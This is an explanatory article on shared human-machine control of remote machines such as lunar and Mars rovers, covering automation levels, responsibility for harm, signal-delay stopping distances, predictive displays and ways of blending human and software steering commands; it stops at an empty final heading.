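# Shared human-machine control and responsibility in high-stakes remote operations

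## What does it mean to share control with a distant machine?

Remote operation means running a machine from somewhere else. Operators on Earth send commands to rovers on the Moon and Mars, and operators on shore can steer ships that carry no crew. In most such systems, people and software divide the work, so engineers have to settle whether a person or the software makes each decision. Lawyers and moral philosophers ask who is responsible when the machine does harm.

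One example is VIPER (the Volatiles Investigating Polar Exploration Rover), which NASA plans to send to the Moon's south polar region in 2027 to look for water in craters that sunlight never reaches. According to Xinhua's *NASA advances lunar rover development for future Moon Base* (2026), VIPER should drive more than 30 kilometres. NASA has also ordered rovers that can carry astronauts, and operators on Earth will drive those before any crew arrives.

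An imaginary rover similar to VIPER is at the foot of a slope, and the crater that the scientists want to study is on the far side. The soil ahead may be firm or loose, and going around would use much of the battery. Should the rover cross the slope?

### Ways of driving

In direct teleoperation, a driver on Earth watches the camera pictures, makes that decision and every small one after it, and sends a command for each turn and stop. In supervisory control, the driver sets a goal and some limits, such as "reach the crater rim and never tilt more than 15 degrees". The software then drives while the driver watches and intervenes when needed.

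A supervisor's instructions can be quite detailed. Someone using a robot arm to take a nut off a bolt might program it to grip the nut, turn it half a turn, then pull. If the arm meets strong resistance, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm lets go, turns back and starts again. The person writes and starts the program, but the arm responds to the force it measures without further instructions. A rover can climb in the same way, driving half a metre at a time and stopping if its wheels turn further than it has travelled.

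Engineers use "shared control" more narrowly than its everyday meaning suggests, for cases where a human and a machine act on the same task at the same time and their inputs together determine the command. For example, a driver pushes a joystick forward, the software detects a slipping wheel and reduces the speed, and the motors receive a blend of the two inputs. Douer and Meyer (2018) describe shared control similarly in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. People and machines can also cooperate at higher levels, on manoeuvres and goals, but *Shared control is the sharp end of cooperation* proposes reserving the term for cooperation at the level of control itself. By that definition, a driver and a route planner that choose a path together are cooperating, but they share control only if both also influence how the wheels turn.

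In traded control, human and machine take turns. The driver might steer to the foot of the slope, hand over to the software for the climb, and take the rover back at the top. A single drive can mix these arrangements. For example, a supervisor who steps in to steer by hand is trading control with the machine.

### Inside a single decision

"Should the rover cross?" sounds like one decision, but several jobs go into it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a way to separate them, which has become standard. Their model has four stages:

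1. Acquiring information: the cameras photograph the slope and a sensor measures the rover's tilt.
2. Analysing it: someone or something turns the pictures into a map of the ground and estimates the chance of a slide.
3. Choosing an action: cross, go round or stay put.
4. Carrying it out: the wheels turn.

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from not at all to completely. On one rover, software might take the pictures, build the map and drive the wheels, but leave the choice of route to a person. On another, a person might point the cameras and mark the dangerous ground by eye, and software would then pick the route. Both rovers are "semi-autonomous", but they will go wrong in different ways, because the first depends on a person's judgement about where to go and the second on a person's ability to spot loose soil.

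The model was meant to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. It was based on the premise that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", as the slope example shows. Once software does the analysis, the driver reads a map instead of the ground itself. If the map leaves out a patch of loose soil, the driver may have no other way to learn of it. The driver still chooses the route, but the software has already determined much of what the driver can know about the ground.

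The four stages work well as a checklist of the work that somebody has to do, but less well as a description of how operators behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to a fellow researcher's critique, agree that models of this kind, built on theories of how people process information, may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They add that the predictions can differ frustratingly from what observers see in real life. So a designer can use the stages to divide up the work, but would still need to test that division with real operators.

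### The ten-level scale and its limits

An older scheme describes how far a machine acts by itself. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and set out ten levels of automation. Their table ran to three pages, and most later authors print a condensed version. Applied to the slope, it looks like this:

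| Level | What happens at the foot of the slope |
|---|---|
| 1 | The driver does everything, with no help from the software. |
| 2 | The software lists all the possible routes. |
| 3 | The software narrows the list to a few. |
| 4 | The software suggests one route. |
| 5 | The software suggests a route and drives it if the driver approves. |
| 6 | The software announces a route, gives the driver a limited time to veto it, then drives. |
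| 7 | The software drives, then always reports what it did. |
| 8 | The software drives and reports only if the driver asks. |
| 9 | The software drives and itself determines whether to report. |
| 10 | The software decides everything and takes no account of the driver. |

Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the scale was a response to the popular 1970s belief that a system was either automated or not, and that the levels in the 1978 report were never meant as design guidance. Many people used them that way anyway. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken them "more seriously than were expected".

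The four stages suggest that one number cannot describe how automated a whole rover is, since a rover may be highly automated at one stage and manual at the next. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) gives several further reasons. The title of the original table confined it to "a single elemental decisive step", and crossing a slope takes many such steps. The number also depends on the size of the task. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. For example, a rover that can hold its wheels at a steady speed is fully autonomous at that task.

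A more damaging objection is that higher levels may not always give the machine more power. At level 3 the software only draws up a shortlist of routes, but a driver with no other source of routes can't choose any that it leaves out. A level 5 system that proposes a route to a driver with a good independent map might well have less influence than this on where the rover ends up.

Johnson and colleagues trace part of the confusion to the word "autonomy", which can mean doing a job without help or being free from outside control. A rover that can plan and drive a whole route, but moves only when told to, has a great deal of the first kind and almost none of the second. They propose replacing the single scale with a list of what each side needs from the other at every step. Before approving a route, for instance, the driver needs the reasons for the software's choice and some measure of its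 confidence, and the software needs information about the driver's limits. Johnson and colleagues are arguing for their own design method, but their list does record whether the driver has any basis for approving the route, which a level leaves out. The ten levels are still useful for describing one well-defined decision, but it is a mistake to assign one to the whole rover.

### Permission, veto and ability

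The step from level 5 to level 6 in the table matters a great deal in remote operation. At level 5 the human is in the loop and the rover waits for approval, whereas at level 6 the human is on the loop and the rover proceeds unless someone stops it.

The difference is clearest when the radio link fails. With a human in the loop, the rover waits at the foot of the slope for approval, and the mission loses time but probably not the rover. With a human on the loop, the rover goes ahead because no one has stopped it. Signal delay also makes a veto less useful by reducing the time available to use it. An engineer interviewed by Smith, Mott and Williams in *Robot, Take the Joystick* described a mission with a lag of an hour or more and operations that last only a few minutes. A veto sent from Earth during those minutes would arrive after the operations had ended.

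Authority over a distant machine is the recognised power to make a decision. Ability is what it takes to make that decision well and in time, including skill, information, tools and a working link. Mission rules can grant authority to someone who lacks the ability to use it well. The people Smith and colleagues interviewed about their systems knew this, and sometimes granted authority anyway. One company let people abort its spacecraft's operations to build trust in the system, although an abort at the wrong moment could have put the whole operation at higher risk. Another interviewee gave astronauts a role the system did not need so that they would feel involved in the mission. The study covers only five people, each from a different company, so it shows that humans are sometimes given a role for reasons other than safety, but not how common this is.

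The opposite mismatch is also possible. A rover may detect wheel slip long before anyone on Earth could, but not be authorized to brake.

### Who is responsible for the crash?

Suppose the software rates the slope as safe, the driver approves the route, and the rover sets off. Halfway across, the soil gives way. The rover slides into another organisation's seismometer and wrecks it. The driver's job included stopping the rover if it slipped, but the pictures of the slide reached Earth after the collision. Investigators find that engineers had tested the software only on firm ground. A manager knew this, cleared the software for loose soil anyway, and did not tell the driver. The agency running the rover had agreed by contract to pay the seismometer's owner for any damage.

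Who was responsible? Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate four senses of the word, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) reports a set of plain questions from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which help to keep the senses apart. Here they are in slightly altered words, each with a verdict on the crash:

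- Role responsibility (whose duty was it to do something?): The driver had the duty to stop the rover when it slipped.
- Causal responsibility (what made this happen?): The software's wrong rating, the manager's clearance and the driver's approval all contributed to the collision.
- Moral responsibility (who deserves blame or praise?): The manager deserves blame and the driver does not.
- Legal responsibility (who is liable?): The agency must pay for the seismometer, because it promised to.

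The causal verdict includes several causes, which is normal. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory: something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. The loose soil, the steepness, the wrong rating and the approval were together enough. Without the rating, the others would not have been enough, so the rating was a cause. This test determines only whether something was a cause. Causal responsibility can also mean how much each cause contributed, and Douer and Meyer try to quantify the human's share.

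Porter and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it, could in practice have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. To deserve blame, they must also have failed in a moral duty or in the care that people owe one another. The driver approved the route but had no way of knowing that the rating was unreliable, and could not have stopped the slide in time. The manager meets every condition. The software meets none of the conditions that involve choice, and Porter and colleagues treat such systems as neither moral agents nor legal persons. In their view, software can have tasks and cause harm, but duties and debts belong to people and institutions.

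Porter and colleagues list causation among the conditions for legal liability. *What's my role?* (2024) points out that a person can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. The two positions are compatible if somebody has to have caused the harm, but not necessarily the party that pays.

### Duties that nobody could carry out

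The driver's position in this story illustrates the central difficulty of remote operation. The driver had a duty to stop the rover but lacked the information to foresee the danger and the time to act once it appeared. In other cases, the operator lacks the power to act. Douer and Meyer call this a discrepancy between role responsibility and causal responsibility, and describe three ways it arises.

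Sometimes the person lacks authority. If a driver needs a flight director's consent to send a stop command, the director can prevent the driver from carrying out a duty. Sometimes the person has authority but the automation makes it hard to use well, for instance by showing a green line across the slope without showing how the software judged the soil. Less obviously, a driver may have every permission and a clear display and still make almost no difference to how often the rover slides, because the outcome depends mostly on the software and the ground. Douer and Meyer note that the law may hold the human fully responsible in any of these situations. The same worry motivates calls for meaningful human control, which requires that people's reasons, knowledge and authority actually shape what a machine does.

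Porter and colleagues offer a test that designers can apply before anything goes wrong. A duty should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with their other duties. "Stop the rover if it slips" is clear, but a driver on Earth can't do it when the slide ends before the pictures arrive. The agency could rewrite the duty as "send a stop command as soon as the pictures show a slip". That would be fairer to the driver, but it wouldn't protect the seismometer.

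Protecting the seismometer requires a duty that someone can carry out in time. The rover could stop itself when its wheels slip if its designers gave it the sensors to detect slipping and let it stop without a command. Unlike the driver, the people who tested and cleared the software months before the drive had the test results and time to act on them.

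## How does signal delay limit human control?

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A signal takes little more than a thousandth of a second to reach a spacecraft 400 kilometres overhead, about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. An operator who sends a command waits at least twice as long to see the result, or about 2.6 seconds for the Moon.

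Real links are slower than this because software compresses pictures and checks commands, ground networks pass data from station to station, and relay satellites carry signals for machines that have no direct view of Earth. Jetter, Raule and colleagues give typical round-trip delays of a few hundred milliseconds for low orbit and 5 to 14 seconds for the Moon in *Mixed-Initiative Dynamic Autonomy Through Variable Levels of Immersion and Control (MIDA-VIC)*.

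Older systems in Earth orbit had much longer delays. In 1999, Imaida, Yokokohji and colleagues controlled a robot arm on a Japanese satellite from the ground with a round trip of about seven seconds (*Ground–Space Bilateral Teleoperation of ETS-VII Robot Arm by Direct Bilateral Coupling*, 2004). Penin and Matsumoto give the same figure as typical for Earth orbit in *Teleoperation With Time Delay*. Even through a relay satellite 36,000 kilometres up, the signal would have spent only about half a second of that in flight. Better equipment can remove much of this delay, but it can't bring the round trip between the Earth and the Moon below 2.6 seconds.

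### Stopping in time

Suppose a rock comes into view of a rover's camera. The image takes half the round-trip delay to reach the driver, the driver takes a moment to react, and the stop command takes the other half to reach the rover. The rover keeps moving at speed v during this time, so it travels v(T + r) before it starts to brake, where T is the round-trip delay and r is the driver's reaction time.

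Then it has to slow down. With a steady deceleration a, stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The whole distance is:

d = v(T + r) + v²/(2a)

A lunar rover moving at 2 metres per second, with a 3-second round-trip signal delay, a 1-second reaction time and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, travels 8 metres before it starts braking and 2 metres while braking, for a total of 10 metres. The table compares this with other cases, using the same reaction time and deceleration.

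| Vehicle | Speed | Round trip | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar rover, driver on board | 2 m/s | none | 2 m | 2 m | 4 m |
| Lunar rover, driver on Earth | 2 m/s | 3 s | 8 m | 2 m | 10 m |
| The same, on a slower link | 2 m/s | 8 s | 18 m | 2 m | 20 m |
| Fast lunar rover, driver on Earth | 6.7 m/s | 3 s | 27 m | 22 m | 49 m |
| Mars rover, driver on Earth | 0.025 m/s | 20 min | 30 m | under 1 mm | 30 m |

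The Mars rover is 80 times slower than the first lunar rover, yet a driver on Earth needs three times as much distance to stop it. The rover covers almost all of that distance during the signal delay, so its brakes hardly matter. Drivers of Mars rovers therefore send routes and goals in advance instead of steering in real time.

Jalopnik's *The Next Lunar Rover Might Be Driven From 238,900 Miles Away* describes Lunar Outpost's plan to have someone in Colorado drive its Eagle lunar rover at 15 miles per hour (6.7 metres per second). By the formula, that driver would need to spot a dangerous rock about 50 metres away, even on a nearly ideal link. The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the driver recognises the rock in the first picture that shows it.

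### Why steering starts to swing

Delay also makes it hard to follow a line, even on ground with no rocks. If the rover drifts left, the driver sees this three seconds late and steers right. For the next three seconds the picture still shows the rover on the left, so the driver keeps steering right. By the time the picture shows the rover back on the line, the rover is already well past it. The driver then steers left and overshoots in the other direction.

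A simple model shows when delay makes the rover swing further and further from the line. Let x be the rover's distance from the line and L the total delay, including the driver's reaction time. Suppose the driver moves the rover back towards the line at a rate proportional to the error on the screen, so that dx/dt = −k·x(t − L). The swings die away only if kL is below π/2, or about 1.57, and the rover returns without overshooting only if kL is no more than about 0.37. If L is 4 seconds, removing 40% of the visible error per second makes the swings keep growing. To avoid overshooting, the driver can remove only about 9% per second. A real rover is harder to control than the one in this model because it has to turn before it can move sideways.

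A driver can keep a rover steady despite the delay by making gentle corrections, but these are too slow to follow a path that bends quickly. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* describes this as a limit on bandwidth, meaning how fast a change the operator and machine together can follow, and supports the analysis with an experiment in which a person tracked a target in real time.

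Earnest (2012) recounts in *Stanford Cart* how James Adams, a graduate student at Stanford, built a small cart with a television camera in 1960 and 1961 and delayed its steering commands with a loop of magnetic tape. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory then assumed that someone on Earth could drive a vehicle on the Moon by television. Adams found that with a delay of about two and a half seconds, drivers over-steered and could not reliably control the cart above 0.3 kilometres per hour, far below walking pace.

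Force feedback can cause a similar problem. If an operator's handle pushes back when a remote robot arm touches something, a delayed push can move the operator's hand and send an unintended command. Careful design can prevent this. Imaida and colleagues built a force-feedback system that stayed stable even with a seven-second delay, and tested it on tasks such as tracing a slope and putting a peg in a hole.

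### Moving and waiting

People tend to find their own way to avoid the swings that delay causes. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) had volunteers grasp a small block with a simple remote gripper at delays of up to 3.2 seconds. In a follow-up, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) found that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a small movement without feedback, waited for the picture to catch up, then made the next one.

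This strategy is slow but predictable. The completion time is roughly the time the task takes without delay, plus one delay and one reaction time for each wait. A task that takes 10 seconds without delay and needs five waits would take about 26 seconds with a 3-second delay and a 0.2-second reaction time.

Ferrell's gripper could move in only two directions. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with an arm that could move and turn much like a human arm. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg while watching video delayed by 3.5 seconds. Move-and-wait still worked, and completion time still rose in proportion to the number of waits. Final positioning took a larger share of the total time than it did without delay, because precise work needs more small corrections and each correction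 requires another wait.

Unlike a block, a rover on loose soil may move while the operator waits. Litaker, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies*, tested remote rover driving for NASA in a simulation of the Moon's south pole. Eight operators drove six routes with no delay and then again with a 4-second round-trip delay. With the delay, their average speed fell from 3.24 to 2.56 kilometres per hour, and five of the eight drove in a start-stop pattern. The group braked 3,873 times with the delay and 453 times without it.

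The rover hit rocks 959 times with the delay and 861 times without, a difference small enough to be chance. The delay seems mainly to have increased the time and effort operators needed, and their average workload score rose from 54 to 68 out of 100. But everyone drove without the delay first, so practice may have hidden some of its effect. Steep slopes with poor grip were especially difficult, and operators found it nearly impossible to react to a slip.

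These operators drove over eight times faster than Adams's limit, despite a longer delay. This is probably partly because Adams kept the cart's speed constant during each run, so the drivers could not stop and wait. The NASA operators could, and they also had a navigation map and a camera they could turn and zoom.

Litaker and colleagues then tested delays of 6 and 8 seconds, and average speeds fell to 2.03 and 1.76 kilometres per hour. This second study used different routes and only two operators, who had more training and better controls, so the four speeds do not isolate the effect of delay. Even at the slowest speed, a rover would cover NASA's target of 6 kilometres a day in under three and a half hours. This suggests that people can drive a lunar rover a useful distance despite the delay, provided they can go slowly and stop when they are unsure. However, the simulation assumed a continuous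 high-quality link, which a rover among craters may not have.

### Showing the operator the future

A predictive display is designed to spare the operator the wait for feedback. A computer near the operator calculates how the remote machine will respond to a command and shows the result immediately, before the machine carries out the command.

Paul Braisted, another Stanford student, added a predictive display to Adams's cart. According to Earnest, a small computer used the steering commands already sent to put a bright dot on the screen where the cart would be when the next command took effect. Drivers could now control the cart at 8 kilometres per hour, over 25 times the earlier limit. The dot prevented repeated over-steering because drivers no longer had to wait to see the effect of their last command.

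The predictive display could not show drivers an obstacle that the camera had not yet captured. At 8 kilometres per hour, the cart travelled more than 5 metres during the delay, and Earnest points out that a driver cannot avoid an unseen obstacle closer than that. A predictive display can therefore make steering stable again, but it does not shorten the stopping distance.

The prediction also has to be right. *The Use of Virtual Fixtures to Enhance Operator Performance* (Rosenberg, 1993) argues that the need for accurate models restricts predictive displays to simple tasks in places that people know well in advance. Modern computers can draw much richer models than those of 1993, but more computing power won't reveal how firm the soil is if nobody has measured it. The display could then show the rover driving across a slope while the real one slides.

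### Guides that do not wait for the signal

Rosenberg proposed the virtual fixture, an artificial guide that the operator can feel or see. It works like a ruler, which guides the hand along a straight line so that the person drawing doesn't have to watch and correct it constantly. Because the virtual fixture exists on the operator's side of the link, the hand feels it immediately, however late the pictures are.

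In one test, six people wore a mechanical arm frame that controlled a robot on the other side of the laboratory to move a peg from one hole to another. Without a guide, the task took 36% longer on average with a delay of 250 milliseconds and 44% longer with a delay of 450 milliseconds. When guide surfaces steered the hand towards the target hole, the increase at 450 milliseconds was about 2%, too small to distinguish from no increase.

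Rosenberg also tried a flat surface on which people rested their other hand. It gave them a fixed point of reference but did not guide the peg, and at the longer delay the task still took 43% longer. So the benefit came mostly from guiding the movement.

Rosenberg presents fixtures as suitable for unfamiliar places because they don't require a detailed model of the site. The experiment supports this only in part. Its fixtures were acrylic sheets that Rosenberg had lined up in advance with a hole that never moved, and a fixture can't guide an operator to a target unless someone already knows where the target is. The delays were also under half a second, much shorter than those for the Moon. For a rover, a fixture might be a corridor on the driver's map, with the joystick unable to steer the rover outside it. This would stop a careless command from driving the rover out of the corridor, but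 the rover could still slide out if the ground gave way.

### Moving the driver closer

A signal's travel time depends on distance, so the only way to shorten it is to put the operator nearer to the machine. Fong, Kring and colleagues (2017) propose that astronauts near the Moon could operate robots on its surface. They describe two preparatory experiments, one using the International Space Station and the other a rover built by students.

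*Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017) describes an experiment in which people explored Moon-like terrain on Earth with a remotely driven rover. Raising the delay from at most 0.4 seconds, as for a driver on a crewed station near the Moon, to 2.6 seconds, as for a driver on Earth, made exploration take two and a half times as long.

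Cutting the delay to 0.4 seconds would, by the stopping formula, reduce the stopping distance of a rover moving at 2 metres per second from 10 metres to just under 5. The driver would still need a good picture, and the same researchers concluded from a related experiment that operators need at least five frames per second to explore effectively. A rover that only a nearby crew can drive quickly will have to slow down again whenever the crew leaves.

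### The deadline rule

Some harms happen too fast for any of these methods. A remote operator can't respond in time if the interval between the first sign of danger a sensor could detect and irreversible harm is shorter than the signal's round trip plus the time the operator needs to decide. In these cases, people can only decide in advance, by setting limits on what the machine may do without asking.

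Deciding what to do can take longer than the signal delay. A driver may need one second to hit a stop button, but a team may need an hour to agree on whether a slope is safe. The deadline for acting also depends on when the harm becomes irreversible, which may be long after something first goes wrong. Engineers often have time to discuss what to do about a rover stuck in sand, but not about one sliding towards a cliff.

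Often the machine needs to make only the first, urgent decision. A rover that stops itself when its wheels slip is safe if the ground will hold it, and people can then take as long as the battery allows to decide whether to go on. *Safeguarded Teleoperation for Lunar Rovers* describes a similar system, in which the driver steers in ordinary conditions and software on the rover overrides the driver's commands in dangerous ones. Stopping is not always an option, however, because some vehicles, such as an aircraft in flight, have to keep moving.

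Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, studied a drone that meets another aircraft while its pilot on the ground controls it over a link with a delay of up to 10 seconds. Their program calculates in advance how long the drone can safely wait for a command, given the other aircraft's position, speed and heading. If the command arrives within that time, the drone takes it into account. Otherwise its own collision-avoidance system acts. In 10,000 simulated encounters, this method made about 16% more use of pilots' commands than the avoidance system alone, without causing any near collisions. The waiting times depend on assumed probabilities for how the other aircraft will turn, climb or change speed, so they could be unsafe if its pilot flew very differently.

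In the simulation with the 8-second delay, Litaker and colleagues report that the rover got stuck on the rim of a crater with a crew member 4 to 5 metres in front of it. The operator could have waited, but instead freed the rover with a short burst of throttle. At speeds above about half a metre per second, the rover would have covered that distance before a stop command could take effect. The operator later called the manoeuvre risky. To protect the crew member, the rover would have needed a limit already in its software, such as a ban on moving forward with anyone that close.

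## How can a human's and a machine's commands be combined?

When a driver and a rover's software both send steering commands, the motors can follow only one. The simplest way to produce it is linear blending, a weighted average of the two:

u = (1 − α)h + αm

The two commands can be blended as (1 − α)h + αm, where h is the human's command, m is the machine's, and α is the machine's share, from 0 (plain teleoperation) to 1 (full autonomy). Suppose a rover's driver commands 2 metres per second, the software detects wheel slip and commands 0.5, and α is 0.6. The rover then moves at 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 metres per second.

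*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) shows that many older methods fit this formula. A system that takes over near the target switches α from 0 to 1. A virtual fixture like Rosenberg's blends the hand's movement with a movement along the guide, and the guide's stiffness sets α. Blending is still common, according to *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026).

### Setting the machine's share

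To help, the software usually has to estimate where the driver wants to go. It could simply pick the nearest goal, but Dragan and Srinivasa propose using the whole path so far. The further out of the way a driver has gone for a goal, the less likely that goal is. In a simple version, with goals that were equally likely at the start:

P(goal) ∝ exp(−detour)

The detour is the distance driven so far, plus the distance still to go, minus the direct distance from the start to the goal. Say a rover has driven 10 metres. Crater A is 5 metres from the rover and 12 metres from the start, so its detour is 3 metres. Crater B is 8 metres from the rover and 17.5 metres from the start, so its detour is 0.5 metres. Although B is further away, it is about 12 times as likely as A, which gives it a probability of 92%.

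This rule can fail when one goal lies on the way to another. A small deviation from the straight line counts more against the nearer goal, so the software may wrongly select the farther one as the driver's destination.

Next, the software needs a measure of confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest either the probability itself or a measure of closeness, c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 10 metres, closeness gives crater B a confidence of 0.2, while the probability gives 0.92. Both measures are reasonable, but they would produce very different amounts of help.

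A rule chosen by the designer then sets α based on confidence. "Timid" assistance increases with confidence but never takes full control. "Aggressive" assistance takes over as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

The last step before sending the command is to apply safety limits. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe one arrangement in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*. An emergency stop cancels every other command. If the operator squeezes a grip button, the operator's command replaces the blended command. A safety filter then trims or rejects any command, including the operator's, that would break limits on position, speed or force. The system sends a new command 50 times a second.

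### Two safe commands and a collision

Suppose a rock is straight ahead of the rover. The driver steers 30 degrees left of it and the software steers 30 degrees right. Either command alone would be safe, but with α at 0.5 they average to zero, and the rover drives into the rock.

Changing α makes the blend safe only when one side gets nearly all the control. If the rover must turn at least 20 degrees to clear the rock, α must be below about 0.17 or above about 0.83.

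Trautman (2015) generalizes this criticism in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*. Linear blending reduces the human's possible plans to one and the machine's to one, then averages them. Trautman proves that if either side has several distinct good options, the result is, in general, not the best available for safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator, however one defines agreement.

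The failure can also be a standstill. In *Breaking the Human-Robot Deadlock*, Trautman (2017) points out that when the human and the robot choose opposite sides of an obstacle, a robot using conventional methods can only freeze or collide. Dragan and Srinivasa had proved that an operator can almost always escape a standstill by changing the command. That helps someone standing beside the robot, but a driver on Earth would first have to see that the rover had stopped, and would lose at least the time of one signal round trip.

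### Choosing a plan together

Trautman's remedy is to keep all the reasonable plans and look for the best pair, one for the human and one for the machine. Each pair gets a score:

score = P(human's plan) × P(machine's plan) × agreement

The machine's probabilities reflect safety and efficiency, so a plan that would hit a rock has a probability close to zero. The agreement term shrinks as the human's and machine's plans become more different. One version is exp(−(difference)²/2γ), where a smaller γ keeps the machine's plan closer to the human's.

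In the rock example, suppose the software gives the right-hand route a probability of 0.6 and the left-hand route 0.4, and treats the driver's choice of left as certain. If γ is 900 square degrees, the agreement term is 1 for the left-hand route and about 0.14 for the right-hand one, which is 60 degrees away from the driver's choice. The left-hand route scores 0.4 and the right-hand one about 0.08, so the rover goes left, even though the software rated the right-hand route slightly better.

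The number of pairs can grow quickly. For example, three human plans and five machine plans make 15 pairs. Trautman's 2017 method keeps only as many pairs as there are plans in the shorter list, in this case three, because the conflicting pairs have negligible weight.

In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, Trautman (2016) argues against the simpler fix of keeping linear blending and rejecting unsafe human commands. In the paper's example, a robot is in a corridor full of people waiting for a lift. The operator hears the lift coming, knows that the crowd is about to clear, and steers straight ahead. The safeguard detects only the crowd, so it rejects the command and sends the robot to the side, where the people entering the lift trap it.

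These examples are thought experiments, and the 2015 work included no trials. The proof shows only that a joint plan is best according to the model's probabilities. If the software has not detected a rock, it may give a high score to a plan that hits the rock.

### Blending a command that arrives late

Delay makes blending harder because the human's command is based on a position the rover has already left. A lunar rover moving at 2 metres per second can travel 8 metres before the driver's response arrives, so "steer 30 degrees left" may reach it after it has passed the rock it was meant to avoid.

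Trautman (2016) suggests treating a delayed command as evidence of what the operator intended. In one example, the operator sees a gap closing and steers right, but the robot's view is blocked. A linear blend gives the delayed command little weight, so the robot continues towards the gap and then has to swerve. A joint planner also assigns the command low confidence, but it keeps the right-hand route under consideration, so the robot is already close to that route when the obstacle comes into view.

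Tabassum and Bai used a similar idea in their drone simulations. When a pilot's command arrived late, their program kept the type of manoeuvre the pilot had chosen and recalculated the details for the drone's new situation. On average, it followed the pilot's preferred approach in 84% of instances.

### How much help do people want?

Dragan and Srinivasa tested timid and aggressive assistance with eight students, who controlled a robot arm by moving their bodies in front of a tracking camera. Each student had to use the arm to grasp one of two objects on a table. The researchers varied whether the object was easy to reach and whether the robot initially predicted the right one. Every student tried both kinds of assistance in all four situations.

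The average task took about 28 seconds. Tasks took 30 seconds longer when the robot's prediction was wrong than when it was right, and 19 seconds longer overall with aggressive assistance than with timid assistance. But the researchers had made the robot's predictions wrong half the time. They estimated that aggressive assistance would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. On hard tasks with a correct prediction, aggressive assistance was faster for every student.

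The students mostly preferred whichever kind of assistance was faster. But when the task was easy and the prediction right, some preferred timid assistance even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's movements without realising that they were no longer in control. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) concludes that the amount of help should depend on the particular user and on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user.

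Assistance based on confidence in a single goal has another drawback, which is that it may offer no help while several goals are still likely. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) address this in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*. For each possible action, their method estimates the remaining cost of reaching every goal, weights each cost by the goal's probability, and adds them up:

Q(action) = Σ P(goal) × Q(action, goal)

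The robot then moves in the direction that lowers the total. Suppose two equally likely sampling sites are 10 metres ahead of a rover, one 2 metres to the left and the other 2 metres to the right. Driving 1 metre forward brings the rover about 0.98 metres closer to both. Driving 1 metre left brings it slightly closer to one site but takes it further from the other, so the average distance increases slightly. The software can therefore help by driving forward before it knows which site the driver wants. Once the rover is directly between the sites, no movement brings it closer to both, and the driver's next command matters most.

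An exact solution would take too much computation, so the method assumes that the goal will become clear at the next step. The robot estimates the goal only from the person's commands. If it also used its own movement, heading towards a goal would make that goal seem more likely, even if the person had done nothing to suggest it.

Javdani and colleagues compared their method with a version of Dragan and Srinivasa's blending. Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each system. With the new method they gave less input and were significantly faster, perhaps partly because it helped from the start, whereas the blending system helped only near an object.

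Even so, the participants leaned towards blending. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the new method), the average was 2.9, though with so few people the preference was not statistically significant. They recognised that the new method was faster but felt less in control when using it, and one disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. Some thought they might like the new method more with practice.

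### Feeling the software's command

When software blends human and machine commands, operators may be unable to tell how much they control, but with force-feedback sharing they can feel it through the control stick. A motor pushes the stick towards the position the software has calculated, the operator pushes it towards the position they want, and the vehicle follows the stick. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *BlenDAgger* that some systems for training robots combine human and machine actions through force in this way, without calculating a blend.

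A simple model shows how this relates to linear blending. If the hand and the motor act like springs with stiffness k_h and k_m, the stick settles at:

u = (k_h·h + k_m·m) / (k_h + k_m)

This is a linear blend with α = k_m/(k_h + k_m), but the operator can change α at any moment by tensing or relaxing the arm. At the rock, equal stiffness still leaves the stick in the middle, but the driver feels the motor pushing back and can give way or push harder. If the driver's arm is five times as stiff as the motor, α falls to about 0.17 and the rover turns 20 degrees left, just enough to clear the rock.

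The motor's strength matters because a driver can easily overlook a weak push, but a strong one may be tiring or impossible to resist.

Because of the delay, designers must also choose where to calculate the push. If the rover's software calculates it, the push reaches the driver late and is based on ground the rover has already crossed. A computer on Earth can make the stick respond at once, but it has to rely on a map, which may be out of date or leave out a rock.

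### Assistance from learned models

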